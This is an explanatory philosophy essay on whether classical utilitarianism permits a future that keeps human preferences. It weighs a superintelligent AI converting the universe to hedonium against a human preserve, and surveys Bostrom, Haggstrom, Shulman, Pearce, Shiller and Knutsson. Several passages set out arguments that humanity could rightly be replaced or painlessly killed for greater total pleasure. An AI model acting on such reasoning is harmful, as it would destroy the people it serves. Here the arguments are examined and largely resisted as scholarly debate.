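# Compromise or maximisation: can a utilitarian accept a future that keeps existing human preferences?

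## Classical utilitarianism, human preferences and what "accept" means

Classical utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, with every being's experience counted equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in Britain between the late eighteenth and late nineteenth centuries. More recently, philosophers have asked what a classical utilitarian should do if they could rearrange matter on a very large scale. Human lives are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the theory, taken literally, seems to imply that they should be replaced with whatever is. Almost nobody wants that, which raises the question of whether a consistent classical utilitarian may accept a future that leaves people, and what they want, largely in place.

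### Three futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched two of the three futures below in a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Haggstrom (2014) quotes and disputes that passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*.

In the all-hedonium future, a superintelligent AI converts the accessible universe into hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Everyone now alive probably dies, because simulating an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

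In the preserve future, the AI leaves the Milky Way alone but still devotes a hundred billion other galaxies to pleasure. Humans and other animals can flourish in the Milky Way for billions of years, with the chance to become something more than human.

In the human-governed future, existing human preferences determine how all resources, near and far, are used. Some matter might still become hedonium if enough people wanted it. The rest would go to whatever else people care about, such as families, art, wilderness, worship and exploration.

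The preserve is one kind of middle-ground future, in which resources serve several aims and value isn't maximised according to any single theory. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, describes a variant in an interview by Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*. He imagines a genetically reformed civilisation living in "gradients of superhuman bliss", surrounded by vast expanses of hedonium.

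The word "hedonium" comes from Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which defines it as "computronium" (matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible) optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy. A passage from Bostrom on the quotation page *Hedonium* describes digital minds in euphoria, without any mental faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps consisting only of reward circuitry. Some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym, but the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry records a broader use that covers whatever a given utilitarian theory treats as valuable.

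Nobody knows whether such matter is possible. Pearce doubts that digital computers could be conscious, and thinks a universe of tiny separate specks of pleasure would be very different from one of large, unified, blissful minds. But the difficulty for human life arises if any feasible use of matter yields more pleasure per unit than people do, regardless of these details.

### What a classical utilitarian believes

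*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, splits classical utilitarianism into six elements. For present purposes they group into four.

The theory is consequentialist, so whether an act is right ultimately depends on the value of its outcome. On this view, breaking a promise is usually bad, but only because it usually has bad results. Likewise, any objection to replacing one population with another must rest on the results.

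Classical utilitarianism is also hedonist. On this view, only conscious experiences are good or bad in themselves, so knowledge, freedom and getting what one wants count only through the experiences they bring. Mulgan (2007) explains in *Understanding Utilitarianism* that Bentham still thought a legislator should, with one or two exceptions, treat people's preferences as the most reliable guide to their happiness. That guide fails for the all-hedonium future, which people do not want even though it would contain far more pleasure.

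Impartiality is the third part. A given quantity of well-being has the same value whoever enjoys it and whenever they enjoy it, so beings that already exist get no extra weight. In the later book *Utilitarianism* (2020), Mulgan stresses that this extends across species. A human's pleasure in a symphony may well exceed anything a spider can feel, but if the spider could appreciate Mozart, its pleasure would count as much as ours.

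Finally, the theory adds up well-being across all lives. On this total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Adding a new happy life therefore makes the world better by the amount of happiness in it. Suppose a world holds ten people, and each life contains 90 units of pleasure and 30 of suffering. Each life nets 60, so the total is 600. Adding an eleventh person who nets 20 raises the total to 620, which is an improvement even though the average falls. Replacing all eleven with 700 very simple minds that net 1 unit each raises the total to 700, which is better still.

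None of these four parts specifies how good an act must be to count as right. Mulgan breaks the standard modern formulation into ten claims, one of which is maximisation, the claim that the right act is the one with the greatest expected value. Someone can drop maximisation and still be a utilitarian, but someone who drops consequentialism or stops caring equally about different times is no longer one.

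The main utilitarian rival to classical utilitarianism is preference utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the satisfaction of preferences, whether or not satisfaction feels good. The two theories agree in most ordinary cases, but Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) lists some where they disagree, such as people who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them blissful experiences, or a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling.

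### Linear and bounded value

How bad it is to leave one galaxy unconverted depends on how value grows with resources. If value is linear, doubling the resources doubles the value. Classical utilitarianism is linear, at least at large scales, because a second galaxy can hold as many happy minds as the first and the theory adds up the happiness of them all. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the research organisation Forethought gives the example of an ideal society that fills the Milky Way, with nothing very good elsewhere. Future people could affect about 20 billion galaxies (a lower count than Bostrom's), so on a linear view this society would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

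Value is bounded when it approaches a ceiling, so that extra resources eventually add almost nothing. Forethought illustrates this with a "common-sense utopia", a flourishing society that never leaves the solar system. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, a bounded view might give that society 0.8 (an illustrative figure), meaning that a single solar system could provide most of the achievable value.

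The distinction explains why Bostrom and Haggstrom describe the same preserve so differently. Bostrom calls the future with the preserve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)", since all but one of a hundred billion galaxies still go to pleasure. Haggstrom replies that the decision affects only the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant. Within that galaxy, the choice might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Both descriptions can be correct. On a linear view, the absolute loss is the same however much hedonium exists elsewhere, because each parcel of resources adds value independently. If total value is bounded, the loss shrinks as hedonium fills the rest of the universe.

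### What preservation might preserve

Existing human preferences are what people alive now want for themselves and the world, including that they and their ways of life continue. "Preserving" these preferences can mean at least three things, and one can happen without the others.

*Continuity* means that people and their ways of life go on. A preserve can provide this even if its inhabitants have no say over anything outside it and strongly disapprove of what happens there.

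*Control* means that present preferences determine how resources are used. Many preferences concern things well beyond the life of the person who holds them. Tomasik mentions deep ecologists, who may want nature left untouched even where no human is there to observe it. The preserve future would badly frustrate someone who felt this way about distant galaxies, however well their own life went. Others would want those galaxies full of people, so control requires some way of settling conflicts. It also requires deciding whether to follow what people want now or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Control does not guarantee continuity, because people might use it to change themselves beyond recognition.

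*Uplift* means keeping what people care about while raising how good life feels, which is roughly Pearce's programme. Pearce pictures today's emotional range as −10 to +10 and proposes genetic changes that would move it to somewhere between +70 and +100. Life would still have better and worse moments, and the worse ones would still carry information, as pain does now. Raal summarises the aim as raising people's emotional baseline while maintaining their "preference architecture", so that they go on pursuing much the same things. But uplift can conflict with control. Tomasik also gives the example of a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful, and raising that person's baseline would be an imposition.

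### Four senses of "accept"

A classical utilitarian who accepts, say, the preserve future might be doing any of four things:

- judging it best, meaning that no other possible future contains a greater total of pleasure minus suffering;
- judging it permissible, meaning that it would not be wrong to bring it about, even if something better were possible;
- choosing it as the best option available, given the real alternatives and their odds of success;
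- binding themselves to it, meaning that they will keep to it even if they later gain the power to do otherwise.

Some invented numbers show how the answers can differ. Suppose the all-hedonium future scores 100 in total pleasure minus suffering, the preserve future 99, the human-governed future 1 and extinction 0. The preserve is then not the best future. Odds, promises and politics do not alter this, because they do not change how much pleasure each future contains.

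Whether the preserve is permissible depends on how good an act must be to count as right, which the four parts of the theory leave open. On Bostrom's strict formulation, an act is permissible only if no feasible alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Anyone who could safely produce a balance of 100 but settles for 99 therefore acts wrongly. *Types of Utilitarianism* tests this standard with the example of Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. A strict maximiser has to call both saving 999 and saving nobody wrong. Satisficing utilitarians, who require only that an act produce enough well-being, can call saving 999 right. Scalar utilitarians rank acts from better to worse without drawing a sharp line between right and wrong, so they can't give a simple yes or no. Richard Yetter Chappell,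 one of the textbook's authors, argues that a utilitarian can use all three standards, each for a different sense of "ought".

A person may also favour the preserve while conceding that it fails the strict test. Bostrom leans this way. He grants that this preference means not giving moral permissibility absolute priority, but maintains that it is still consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom shares the preference but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality that much weight.

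Choosing between futures also depends on which options are available and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose that an attempt at the all-hedonium future has a 50% chance of success and otherwise ends in extinction, while the preserve is certain. The attempt has an expected value of 50 (half of 100), compared with 99 for the preserve. A utilitarian who maximises expected value will choose the preserve while still believing that the all-hedonium future would have been better. If the attempt's chance of success rises above 99%, they will choose the attempt instead. For a strict maximiser who judges acts by their expected value, choosing the preserve then becomes impermissible, because only the best available option is permissible.

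Whether the utilitarian can accept the compromise as binding is a separate question, because the available options can change. A utilitarian might agree to the preserve because rivals could block anything more ambitious, only for those rivals to lose their power a century later. The all-hedonium future would then be safely within reach, with a value of 100 against the preserve's 99. By the same reasoning that led to the agreement, the utilitarian should then break it, unless the breach itself would do enough harm to cancel the gain.

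Philosophers have argued about a general version of this problem since the 1960s. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009) reconstructs an argument by D. H. Hodgson that perfect act-utilitarians, who judge each act by its own consequences, could not make reliable promises to one another. Such agents keep a promise only when doing so has the best consequences, which it does only if the other party expects them to keep it. But the other party knows this and has no reason to expect it until the promiser has a reason to keep the promise, so the expectation never forms. Peter Singer replied that the agents do have a reason to keep their promises, because doing so contributes to a valuable practice. The handout considers this reason weak and easily outweighed, because one broken promise does little damage to the practice.

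A utilitarian can also bind themselves through character. A disposition can be worth having even if it sometimes leads to acts that are not ideal. The handout's example is love for one's children, which makes the world much better by utilitarian standards but leads parents to give their own child a benefit when they could have given a stranger a larger one. Norcross (1997), in *Consequentialism and commitment*, similarly argues that a consequentialist can have genuine commitments to people and principles without self-deception, by using the theory to test which acts are right and letting other motives guide decisions. A utilitarian might therefore have good reason to become someone who would leave the preserve alone, even if converting it, judged as a single act, would one day produce more pleasure.

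## How much value a human-shaped future would forgo

The amount of pleasure in a future depends on how much of the reachable universe its inhabitants use and on how much pleasure they get from each unit of it. A future that follows existing human preferences could fall far short on both counts. People might never leave the solar system, or they might fill every reachable galaxy with lives that produce pleasure inefficiently.

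### Pearce's argument for hedonium

David Pearce puts the case for hedonium bluntly, although he rejects the theory behind it. In an interview, Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, someone for whom ending suffering is all that ultimately matters. His account of what classical utilitarianism implies, which comes from Pearce's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, runs roughly like this:

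1. The early utilitarians wrote for legislators, who could change laws but not the biology of happiness. Mature biotechnology would let people change that too, so the theory has many more options to rank.
2. Only experiences have value, whatever form the matter behind them takes. If some arrangement of matter produces more pleasure than human and animal bodies do, it is better to have that arrangement instead.
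3. Location makes no difference. The best outcome therefore involves self-replicating probes that spread hedonium at close to the speed of light, first through the galaxy and then through the local supercluster. The accelerating expansion of the universe probably stops them from going much further.
4. Time makes no difference either. A utilitarian who refuses to discount the future must give full weight to a hedonium universe that lies centuries or millennia away. If it is technically feasible, they have a duty to work towards it now.

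The second and third steps follow from hedonism and impartiality, given that a more efficient arrangement exists. The fourth also requires maximisation, because it turns a claim about the best outcome into a duty. Pearce explicitly sets aside the complications of uncertain outcomes, but once we account for them, "working towards it" might look nothing like building probes. He thinks that, for the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians must aim for intelligent and varied forms of happiness.

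He also argues that uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, because an intelligent mind has to respond differently to good and bad news. If so, hedonium could not look after itself and might need intelligent caretakers. But they would not have to be human, and a classical utilitarian would want only as many as were needed.

Making people much happier does not solve the problem. Pearce tells Joy that classical utilitarianism would oblige a superintelligence to obliterate even a "blissful super-civilization" if hedonium could take its place. His own programme of genetic uplift would narrow the gap between people and hedonium, but a strict maximiser would still replace people if any gap remained.

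### Ten trillion lives a second

Discussions of the scale of the loss usually start with Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which, according to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, is mainly about the implications of risk-neutral total utilitarianism. The essay's best-known figure is that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster loses over ten trillion potential human lives.

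If the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars and ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, 10²³ people could be alive at any one time. If each lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10¹³, or thirty trillion, fewer lives.

The figure assumes that a civilisation could fill the supercluster, that the lives would be worth living, and that a life that never begins is a loss, just as a life cut short is. A classical utilitarian has to accept the last assumption, but many other people would not. The estimate also treats stars as a wasting resource, because they burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and a late start loses some of that energy for good.

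These are ordinary human lives, however. A human civilisation that spread quickly through the supercluster would avoid this loss entirely, so the figure is an argument against staying small but not yet against a future populated by humans.

A second estimate, which uses computers, comes closer to the latter. If the machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, then one star could run 10²⁵ minds. That is a million billion times the ten billion biological humans in the first estimate, even without redesigning the minds to be happier. The estimate assumes that simulated minds have experiences, which Pearce denies. If he is right, the gap might be much smaller, since hedonium would have to be made of something other than digital computers.

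A utilitarian should favour caution over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for decades at most. On the essay's figures, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

*High risk, low reward* argues that if humanity faces a high level of risk, reducing that risk is worth much less than the astronomical value such arguments give it. Suppose that civilisation has a constant 20% chance of ending each century. It would then survive only four more full centuries on average, and preventing one disaster would mostly leave it exposed to the next. Such risk would lower the expected value of any long future. But if human and hedonium futures face similar risks, it would not much change the ratio between their values, which the rest of the comparison depends on.

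### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to make those sacrifices. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such beings could become feasible. They consider "monster" pejorative and prefer "super-beneficiary" for a being with a superhuman ability to turn resources into well-being.

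They list nine routes to superhuman welfare. Three of them matter mainly to other theories of well-being: preferences that are cheap to satisfy, unusually strong preferences, and superhuman amounts of goods such as knowledge or friendship. The other six bear on pleasure:

- *Reproduction.* Software copies itself quickly and exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow until hardware ran out.
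- *Cost of living.* Digital minds need no food or housing. In one hypothetical case, the energy that supports a human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.
- *Speed.* A digital mind might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human, and so fit many years of experience into one.
- *Hedonic skew.* Evolution rations human pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance. Designers could remove these limits and let a mind spend most of its time feeling good.
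- *Hedonic range.* The best pleasures could be more intense than any that a human brain can produce.
- *Mind scale.* The most efficient size for a mind might be much smaller or much larger than a human's.

The case for a wider hedonic range is evolutionary. An animal can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable gain. Natural selection would therefore tend to favour making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineered mind would not have to inherit that asymmetry. The argument is plausible but speculative, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, because nobody knows what makes one pleasure more intense than another.

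The argument from mind scale depends less on such guesses. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the best policy is to build huge numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, the best policy is to build a few giant ones. Human-sized minds are best only if welfare per unit of resources happens to peak near our size, which would be quite a coincidence. Even then, much of the human brain might be unnecessary. A large part of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

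Running minds faster adds less value for a classical utilitarian than it first appears. Doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, which could instead run a second mind and produce about the same total value. Speed matters more to people who particularly want to benefit existing minds.

The six routes also overlap, so multiplying their effects would exaggerate the result. But human life would be an efficient use of resources only if it were close to the maximum on all six. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, if super-beneficiaries already exist and everyone complies, people should give them all resources and "let humanity perish" once it is no longer useful.

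"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" does not recommend giving everything to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that would gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. It compares three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By total utilitarian standards, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second, assuming value is proportional to resources. The paper suggests that by ordinary human standards the third may also be more than 90% as desirable as the first, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be an astronomical fortune. This second figure is a guess about what people want.

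### Why a pleasant future can miss most of the value

Super-beneficiaries would matter less if many different futures were nearly as good as the best one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought argues that they probably are not. The essay's "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time, free to live almost as they like, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. In *Better Futures*, the introduction to the same series, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the gain from today's world to this utopia might be very small compared with the gain from there to the best feasible futures.

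On a linear view, a future captures most of the available value only if it uses almost all the accessible resources and uses them in almost the best way. The common-sense utopia does not meet the first condition because it stays near Earth. A happy human civilisation spread across every galaxy would meet the first condition but might not meet the second.

How much value a human-shaped future would forgo depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary good ones. Forethought expects the distribution to be "fat-tailed", with a few uses far ahead of the rest, as with wealth and scientific citations. It also mentions a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about hedonium because it relies on people's memories and covers only human brains. A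 more persuasive argument is that the range of possible minds is enormous and evolution has produced only a small part of it, selecting for reproductive success rather than wellbeing.

Value might also be the product of several factors, so that a low score on any one of them makes the total low. In Forethought's toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Under total utilitarianism, similarly, a vast civilisation scores close to zero if its inhabitants are the wrong kind of being.

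Some bounded views avoid this result by giving a single flourishing solar system a high score. Others do not, and the details matter:

- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can affect only a tiny stretch of the curve. A tiny stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the view is linear in practice.
- If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and the view counts goods and bads separately, it becomes very sensitive to suffering. Suppose one flourishing solar system gets halfway to the ceiling, and one miserable solar system gets halfway to an equally distant floor. A universe full of happiness that contains one solar system's worth of misery then scores at most 50%.
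- If the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling, many futures score well. But a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal misery then score the same as extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes the whole thing "mostly great".

Only the last kind of view is easy to satisfy, and what it implies about the million galaxies is hard to believe. A classical utilitarian also cannot adopt a low ceiling on value without giving up the total view.

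### What a preserve would cost

A human preserve accepts the linear view's appetite for resources and tries to satisfy it somewhere else. Pearce and Bostrom propose rather different versions.

Pearce proposes what he calls a "theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective compromise", in which hedonium spreads through the universe but leaves out a "negligible island (or archipelago)" of intelligent minds. He expects most objectors not to care what happens to inert matter outside their own world, since people today wouldn't mind if somebody converted an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon. But the island is not meant for people as they are now. Pearce says no when Joy asks whether human or human-like minds have any place in the future.

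Bostrom's preserve, in *Superintelligence* (pages 219–220), is far larger and more conservative than Pearce's. It covers a whole galaxy and lets its inhabitants stay human. Pearce's aim is to placate objectors, whereas Bostrom wants to spare humanity a sacrifice that would add only a tiny fraction to the total value.

Baum and Owe (2022) generalise the idea in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They leave open where the boundary should run, what happens inside it, and what the rest of the universe is optimised for. They note that only five human probes have ever headed for interstellar space, so people could give up nearly everything beyond the solar system without much change to life as it is now, though they would lose the chance to expand later. Deep ecologists, however, might care what happens to the moon rock.

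To calculate the loss on a linear view, suppose that there are a hundred billion galaxies and that each yields one unit of value as hedonium, or a fraction *e* of a unit if used for human life. The preserve then loses 1 − *e* units, which is at most one part in a hundred billion of the total as long as *e* is not negative. If human preferences govern everything and people devote a share *s* of resources to hedonium, the future achieves a fraction *s* + (1 − *s*)*e* of the maximum value. The table uses *e* = 0.001, purely for illustration.

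| Future | Share of the maximum lost |
|---|---|
| All hedonium | None |
| Milky Way preserve, hedonium elsewhere | 1 part in 100 billion |
| 0.01% of resources for humans, hedonium elsewhere | 1 part in 10,000 |
| Humans govern everything, 1% goes to hedonium | 98.9% |
| Humans govern everything, none goes to hedonium | 99.9% |
| Humans fill the Milky Way, nothing elsewhere | All but 1 part in 10¹⁴ |

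If the guess about efficiency is wrong, the value lost under human government changes a great deal, while the value lost to the preserve hardly changes. If human life were half as efficient as hedonium, a universe full of people would lose half the possible value, and if it were a millionth as efficient, almost all of it.

The table also shows how generous even a tiny share would be. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% would come to ten million galaxies out of a hundred billion. A classical utilitarian who thought that was too much could still offer people one galaxy, or one star.

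### Haggstrom's objection

A very small fraction of a huge total can still be huge. By the computing estimate above, the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars could run at least 10³⁶ human-like minds at once. Keeping the galaxy for biological humans would mean about 10²¹ people instead.

Haggstrom objects on this basis that hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant to the choice. He imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence and choosing between the all-hedonium future and the preserve. He suggests that defending the preserve by pointing to the hedonium in other galaxies may be like defending a murder on the grounds that over seven billion other people are still alive and well.

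On a linear view, he is right about the structure of the choice. Suppose there were only two galaxies and Bostrom kept one for humans. He would lose half the possible value instead of a hundred-billionth, but he would forgo the same number of happy minds. If forgoing those minds is a terrible wrong in one case, it is also a terrible wrong in the other.

The murder comparison is less fair. For most people, murder is terrible largely because it kills someone who wants to live. In Bostrom's case, the all-hedonium option kills people, while the preserve only fails to create new minds. A classical utilitarian can't use this reply, because on that theory a life cut short and a life never begun are the same kind of loss. But Bostrom was not speaking as a strict classical utilitarian, and someone can place great weight on morality while believing that killing is worse than failing to create a life.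 Haggstrom himself admits that he might be seduced by the fractional argument if the choice were his.

Fractions do matter when the outcome is uncertain. Haggstrom's programmer has complete control, so sparing the Milky Way gains nothing elsewhere. But if offering to preserve it slightly increased the chance that the other galaxies become hedonium, perhaps because fewer people would try to stop the project, the offer would be worth making as long as it improved the odds by more than about one part in a hundred billion. The fractional argument is therefore a very strong reason to compromise when the project might fail, though it doesn't justify compromise for someone who could safely take everything.

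### Replacement and world destruction

Even without a utilitarian premise, some people think that humanity should make way for something better. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including love and creativity, and that leaving out human vices will be fairly easy. He adds the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are.

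Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with the more familiar duty not to make the future worse. Most people agree that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own small benefit, even if the people who suffered would not otherwise have existed. Shiller finds no good reason to accept this duty while denying a duty to make the future better. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction, since artificial creatures could have better lives than ours and use fewer resources.

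In his proposal, Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last and living alongside its artificial children. He thinks stepping aside would be the good and decent thing to do, but he doesn't say that anyone who has human children acts wrongly.

His replies to objections are often strong. If imperfection makes life richer, designers can give artificial minds the most rewarding imperfections, which are unlikely to be exactly the ones humans have. If medicine could perfect human beings, they would still need food, land and space. To the objection that humans add diversity, he answers that artificial minds could be more diverse still, and that a "token number" of humans in small communities would preserve the species anyway, so even his defence of extinction allows for a very small human population.

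The argument is weakest in assuming a "comparatively low cost". If people deeply want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates one of their strongest preferences, however comfortable the last generation is. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. That may be a fair criticism of the belief that humans matter more, but people can want their family and culture to go on without believing that. The artificial population would also lose very little by preserving Earth once it could use other stars.

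Dan Faggella, who runs the research company Emerj, has popularised a related idea, the "worthy successor". His podcast, The Trajectory, describes worthy successors as posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he expects such a successor to come from artificial general intelligence. The idea is mostly about who should be in control. A successor might deserve power because it is wise and still have no interest in filling galaxies with pleasure, so a classical utilitarian would support it only as a means.

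Classical utilitarianism has no rule against force, and its critics object to this most strongly. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) begins with a standard objection to negative utilitarianism, that if only suffering matters, it would be right to destroy the world painlessly. He argues that traditional utilitarians face equally bad cases. In "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill everyone painlessly and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the victims already live without any suffering. If total well-being is 1,000 in their paradise and would be 1,001 in its replacement, the theory implies that killing them all is right.

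One reply is that replacement might not be so bad. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a night sky in which each point of light is a blissful robot, and hopes that such beings will take our place. But Tännsjö seems to have a peaceful succession in mind, while Knutsson's cases involve killing. Knutsson also finds killing easier to justify when it prevents something terrible than when it merely brings more happiness into existence. Many people would agree, but a classical utilitarian has to reject this intuition, since on that view a unit of pleasure gained exactly offsets a unit of suffering.

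Another reply is that mass killing would almost never be the best option in practice. Knutsson grants that utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise, and that an attempt to kill everyone with an AI could go wrong and produce vast suffering. He thinks a careful, peaceful approach is plausibly best for a traditional utilitarian.

The figures from "Astronomical Waste" support him. If the resources last about a billion years, delaying everything by a century loses one ten-millionth of the value. Waiting for a peaceful succession would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of failure by more than that. The rest of the universe could also be put to use while the people on Earth live out their lives. So a classical utilitarian has excellent reasons not to attempt mass murder, although those reasons depend on the risks. Knutsson also considers the appeal to good dispositions, or indirect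 utilitarianism, and finds that it does not change the verdict on the act itself.

### When suffering outweighs the rest

The table was based on the assumption that human life always adds value, which is not guaranteed. A future that preserves human preferences may also preserve the harm people do to other minds. A total that counts every being equally could then fall below zero, making that future worse than extinction, which scores zero.

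Farming shows how this might happen. Knutsson reports how the economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Beef cattle scored 6 and 2, pigs −2 and −5, and caged hens −8 and −7. The two disagreed most about chickens raised for meat, which scored 3 and −8. These are only two people's judgements, and they don't establish how a hen's misery compares with a human's happiness. But farmed animals greatly outnumber people, and Forethought thinks their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being so far.

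Digital minds add a further risk, because whatever makes them efficient at producing pleasure could also make them efficient at producing pain. Suppose again that human life is a thousandth as efficient as hedonium, and that some digital minds suffer as intensely as hedonium feels pleasure. If people govern the universe and about 0.1% of resources support such minds, the minds' suffering cancels out all the human happiness. Owners who treated digital workers as ordinary software might reach that threshold without noticing. MacAskill would give suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness, which would lower the threshold to between 0.01% and 0.025%.

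In a Milky Way preserve, the same suffering would be just as bad for those who endured it, but hedonium elsewhere would keep the total positive. Even a galaxy of the worst possible misery would reduce the total by only two parts in a hundred billion. A linear utilitarian would still want to prevent it, for the reason Haggstrom gives. The remedy that sacrifices the least value would be to ban such treatment within the preserve, and its human inhabitants need not lose much as a result. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives.

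### Which futures are available

None of these calculations includes the probability of achieving each future. A preserve that loses only one part in a hundred billion of the possible value is no use if nobody can create it, or if its neighbours overrun it a century later. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes trade between people with different values as the most likely route to a mostly great future if few futures would qualify as such, but only under the right conditions.

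The answer matters to everyone else too, because a utilitarian could be cautious or reckless depending on the alternatives. If the only safe option were a human-governed future worth 0.1% of the maximum, a utilitarian who maximises expected value would rather attempt the all-hedonium future with a 1% chance of success, even if failure meant extinction. If a secure Milky Way preserve were also available, the same utilitarian would make the attempt only if its chance of success were above 99.999999999%.

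## Whether utilitarian theory permits less than the maximum

By the strict maximising standard, someone who could safely fill every galaxy with hedonium would be wrong to keep even one for humans. Many utilitarians find that standard too severe even in everyday cases, since it also makes it wrong to buy a coffee with money that would have done more good elsewhere. They have suggested several ways to relax it, and some of these seem to permit a future that keeps existing human preferences.

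### Settling for good enough

For satisficing utilitarians, an act is right if and only if its outcome is good enough. Michael Slote, who developed the view in the 1980s, describes a hotel manager who finds a poor family whose car has broken down outside. She offers them a cabin for free, choosing the first one that is in good repair and large enough rather than searching the whole list for the best. Slote thinks she acts rightly, and most people would agree.

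A maximiser can agree too, because a longer search would waste her time. But a simple satisficing view would also let her give the family a worse cabin when she knew which one was best and could offer it at no loss to herself.

The view also allows for heroism. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) gives the example of a doctor who could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a remote village. A satisficer can say that the doctor may stay at home, and that going would be beyond his duty. But if he could save the villagers just by posting a box of tablets, he would have to post it.

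The invented scores given earlier were 100 for the all-hedonium future, 99 for the preserve, 1 for the human-governed future and 0 for extinction. A satisficer who sets the threshold at 95 can accept the preserve but not the human-governed future. To accept both, the satisficer could use an absolute standard instead, such as "much better than the world today". But neither standard follows from the theory of pleasure, and it is reasonable to suspect that people choose the threshold to get the answer they want.

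In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley raised a more serious objection, that satisficing permits people to prevent good things for no reason. Suppose that hedonium is already on course to fill a hundred billion galaxies without anyone's help. For no reason, a bystander presses a button that stops it from reaching five billion of them, which stay empty forever. The outcome still scores 95, so under satisficing the bystander has acted rightly. A threshold on total value therefore can't explain what is special about sparing a galaxy for people, because it would equally permit leaving the galaxy empty.

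Some satisficers respond by considering how much the best act would burden the agent. *When Enough Is Not Enough* attributes to Richard Yetter Chappell a version that permits people to do less than the best only when the burden of doing the best exceeds a threshold. On this version, the bystander may not press the button, because leaving it alone is no burden. The article itself proposes that the ratio of utility to burden should be high enough.

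The case for the preserve is mixed. Someone who would die in the all-hedonium future can certainly object that it imposes a heavy burden on them. But they could avoid most of that burden by sparing one planet, so it is unclear why they may keep a galaxy. The ratio version supports the preserve more strongly, since the preserve produces almost all the possible value and requires little sacrifice from the person who chooses it.

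Even a successful satisficing theory would only make the preserve permissible, not required. The all-hedonium future also meets the threshold, so an agent who leaves the Milky Way alone today is permitted to convert it tomorrow. A permission to spare the people who live there protects them much less than a prohibition on replacing them would.

### Better and worse without duty

Alastair Norcross rejects thresholds altogether. Suppose that morality requires people to give 10% of their income to charity. Smith is wavering between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. If the extra 1% is $5,000 for each of them, it does the same amount of good whoever gives it. A utilitarian would try equally hard to persuade either of them to give more, although only Smith would cross the line from wrong to right.

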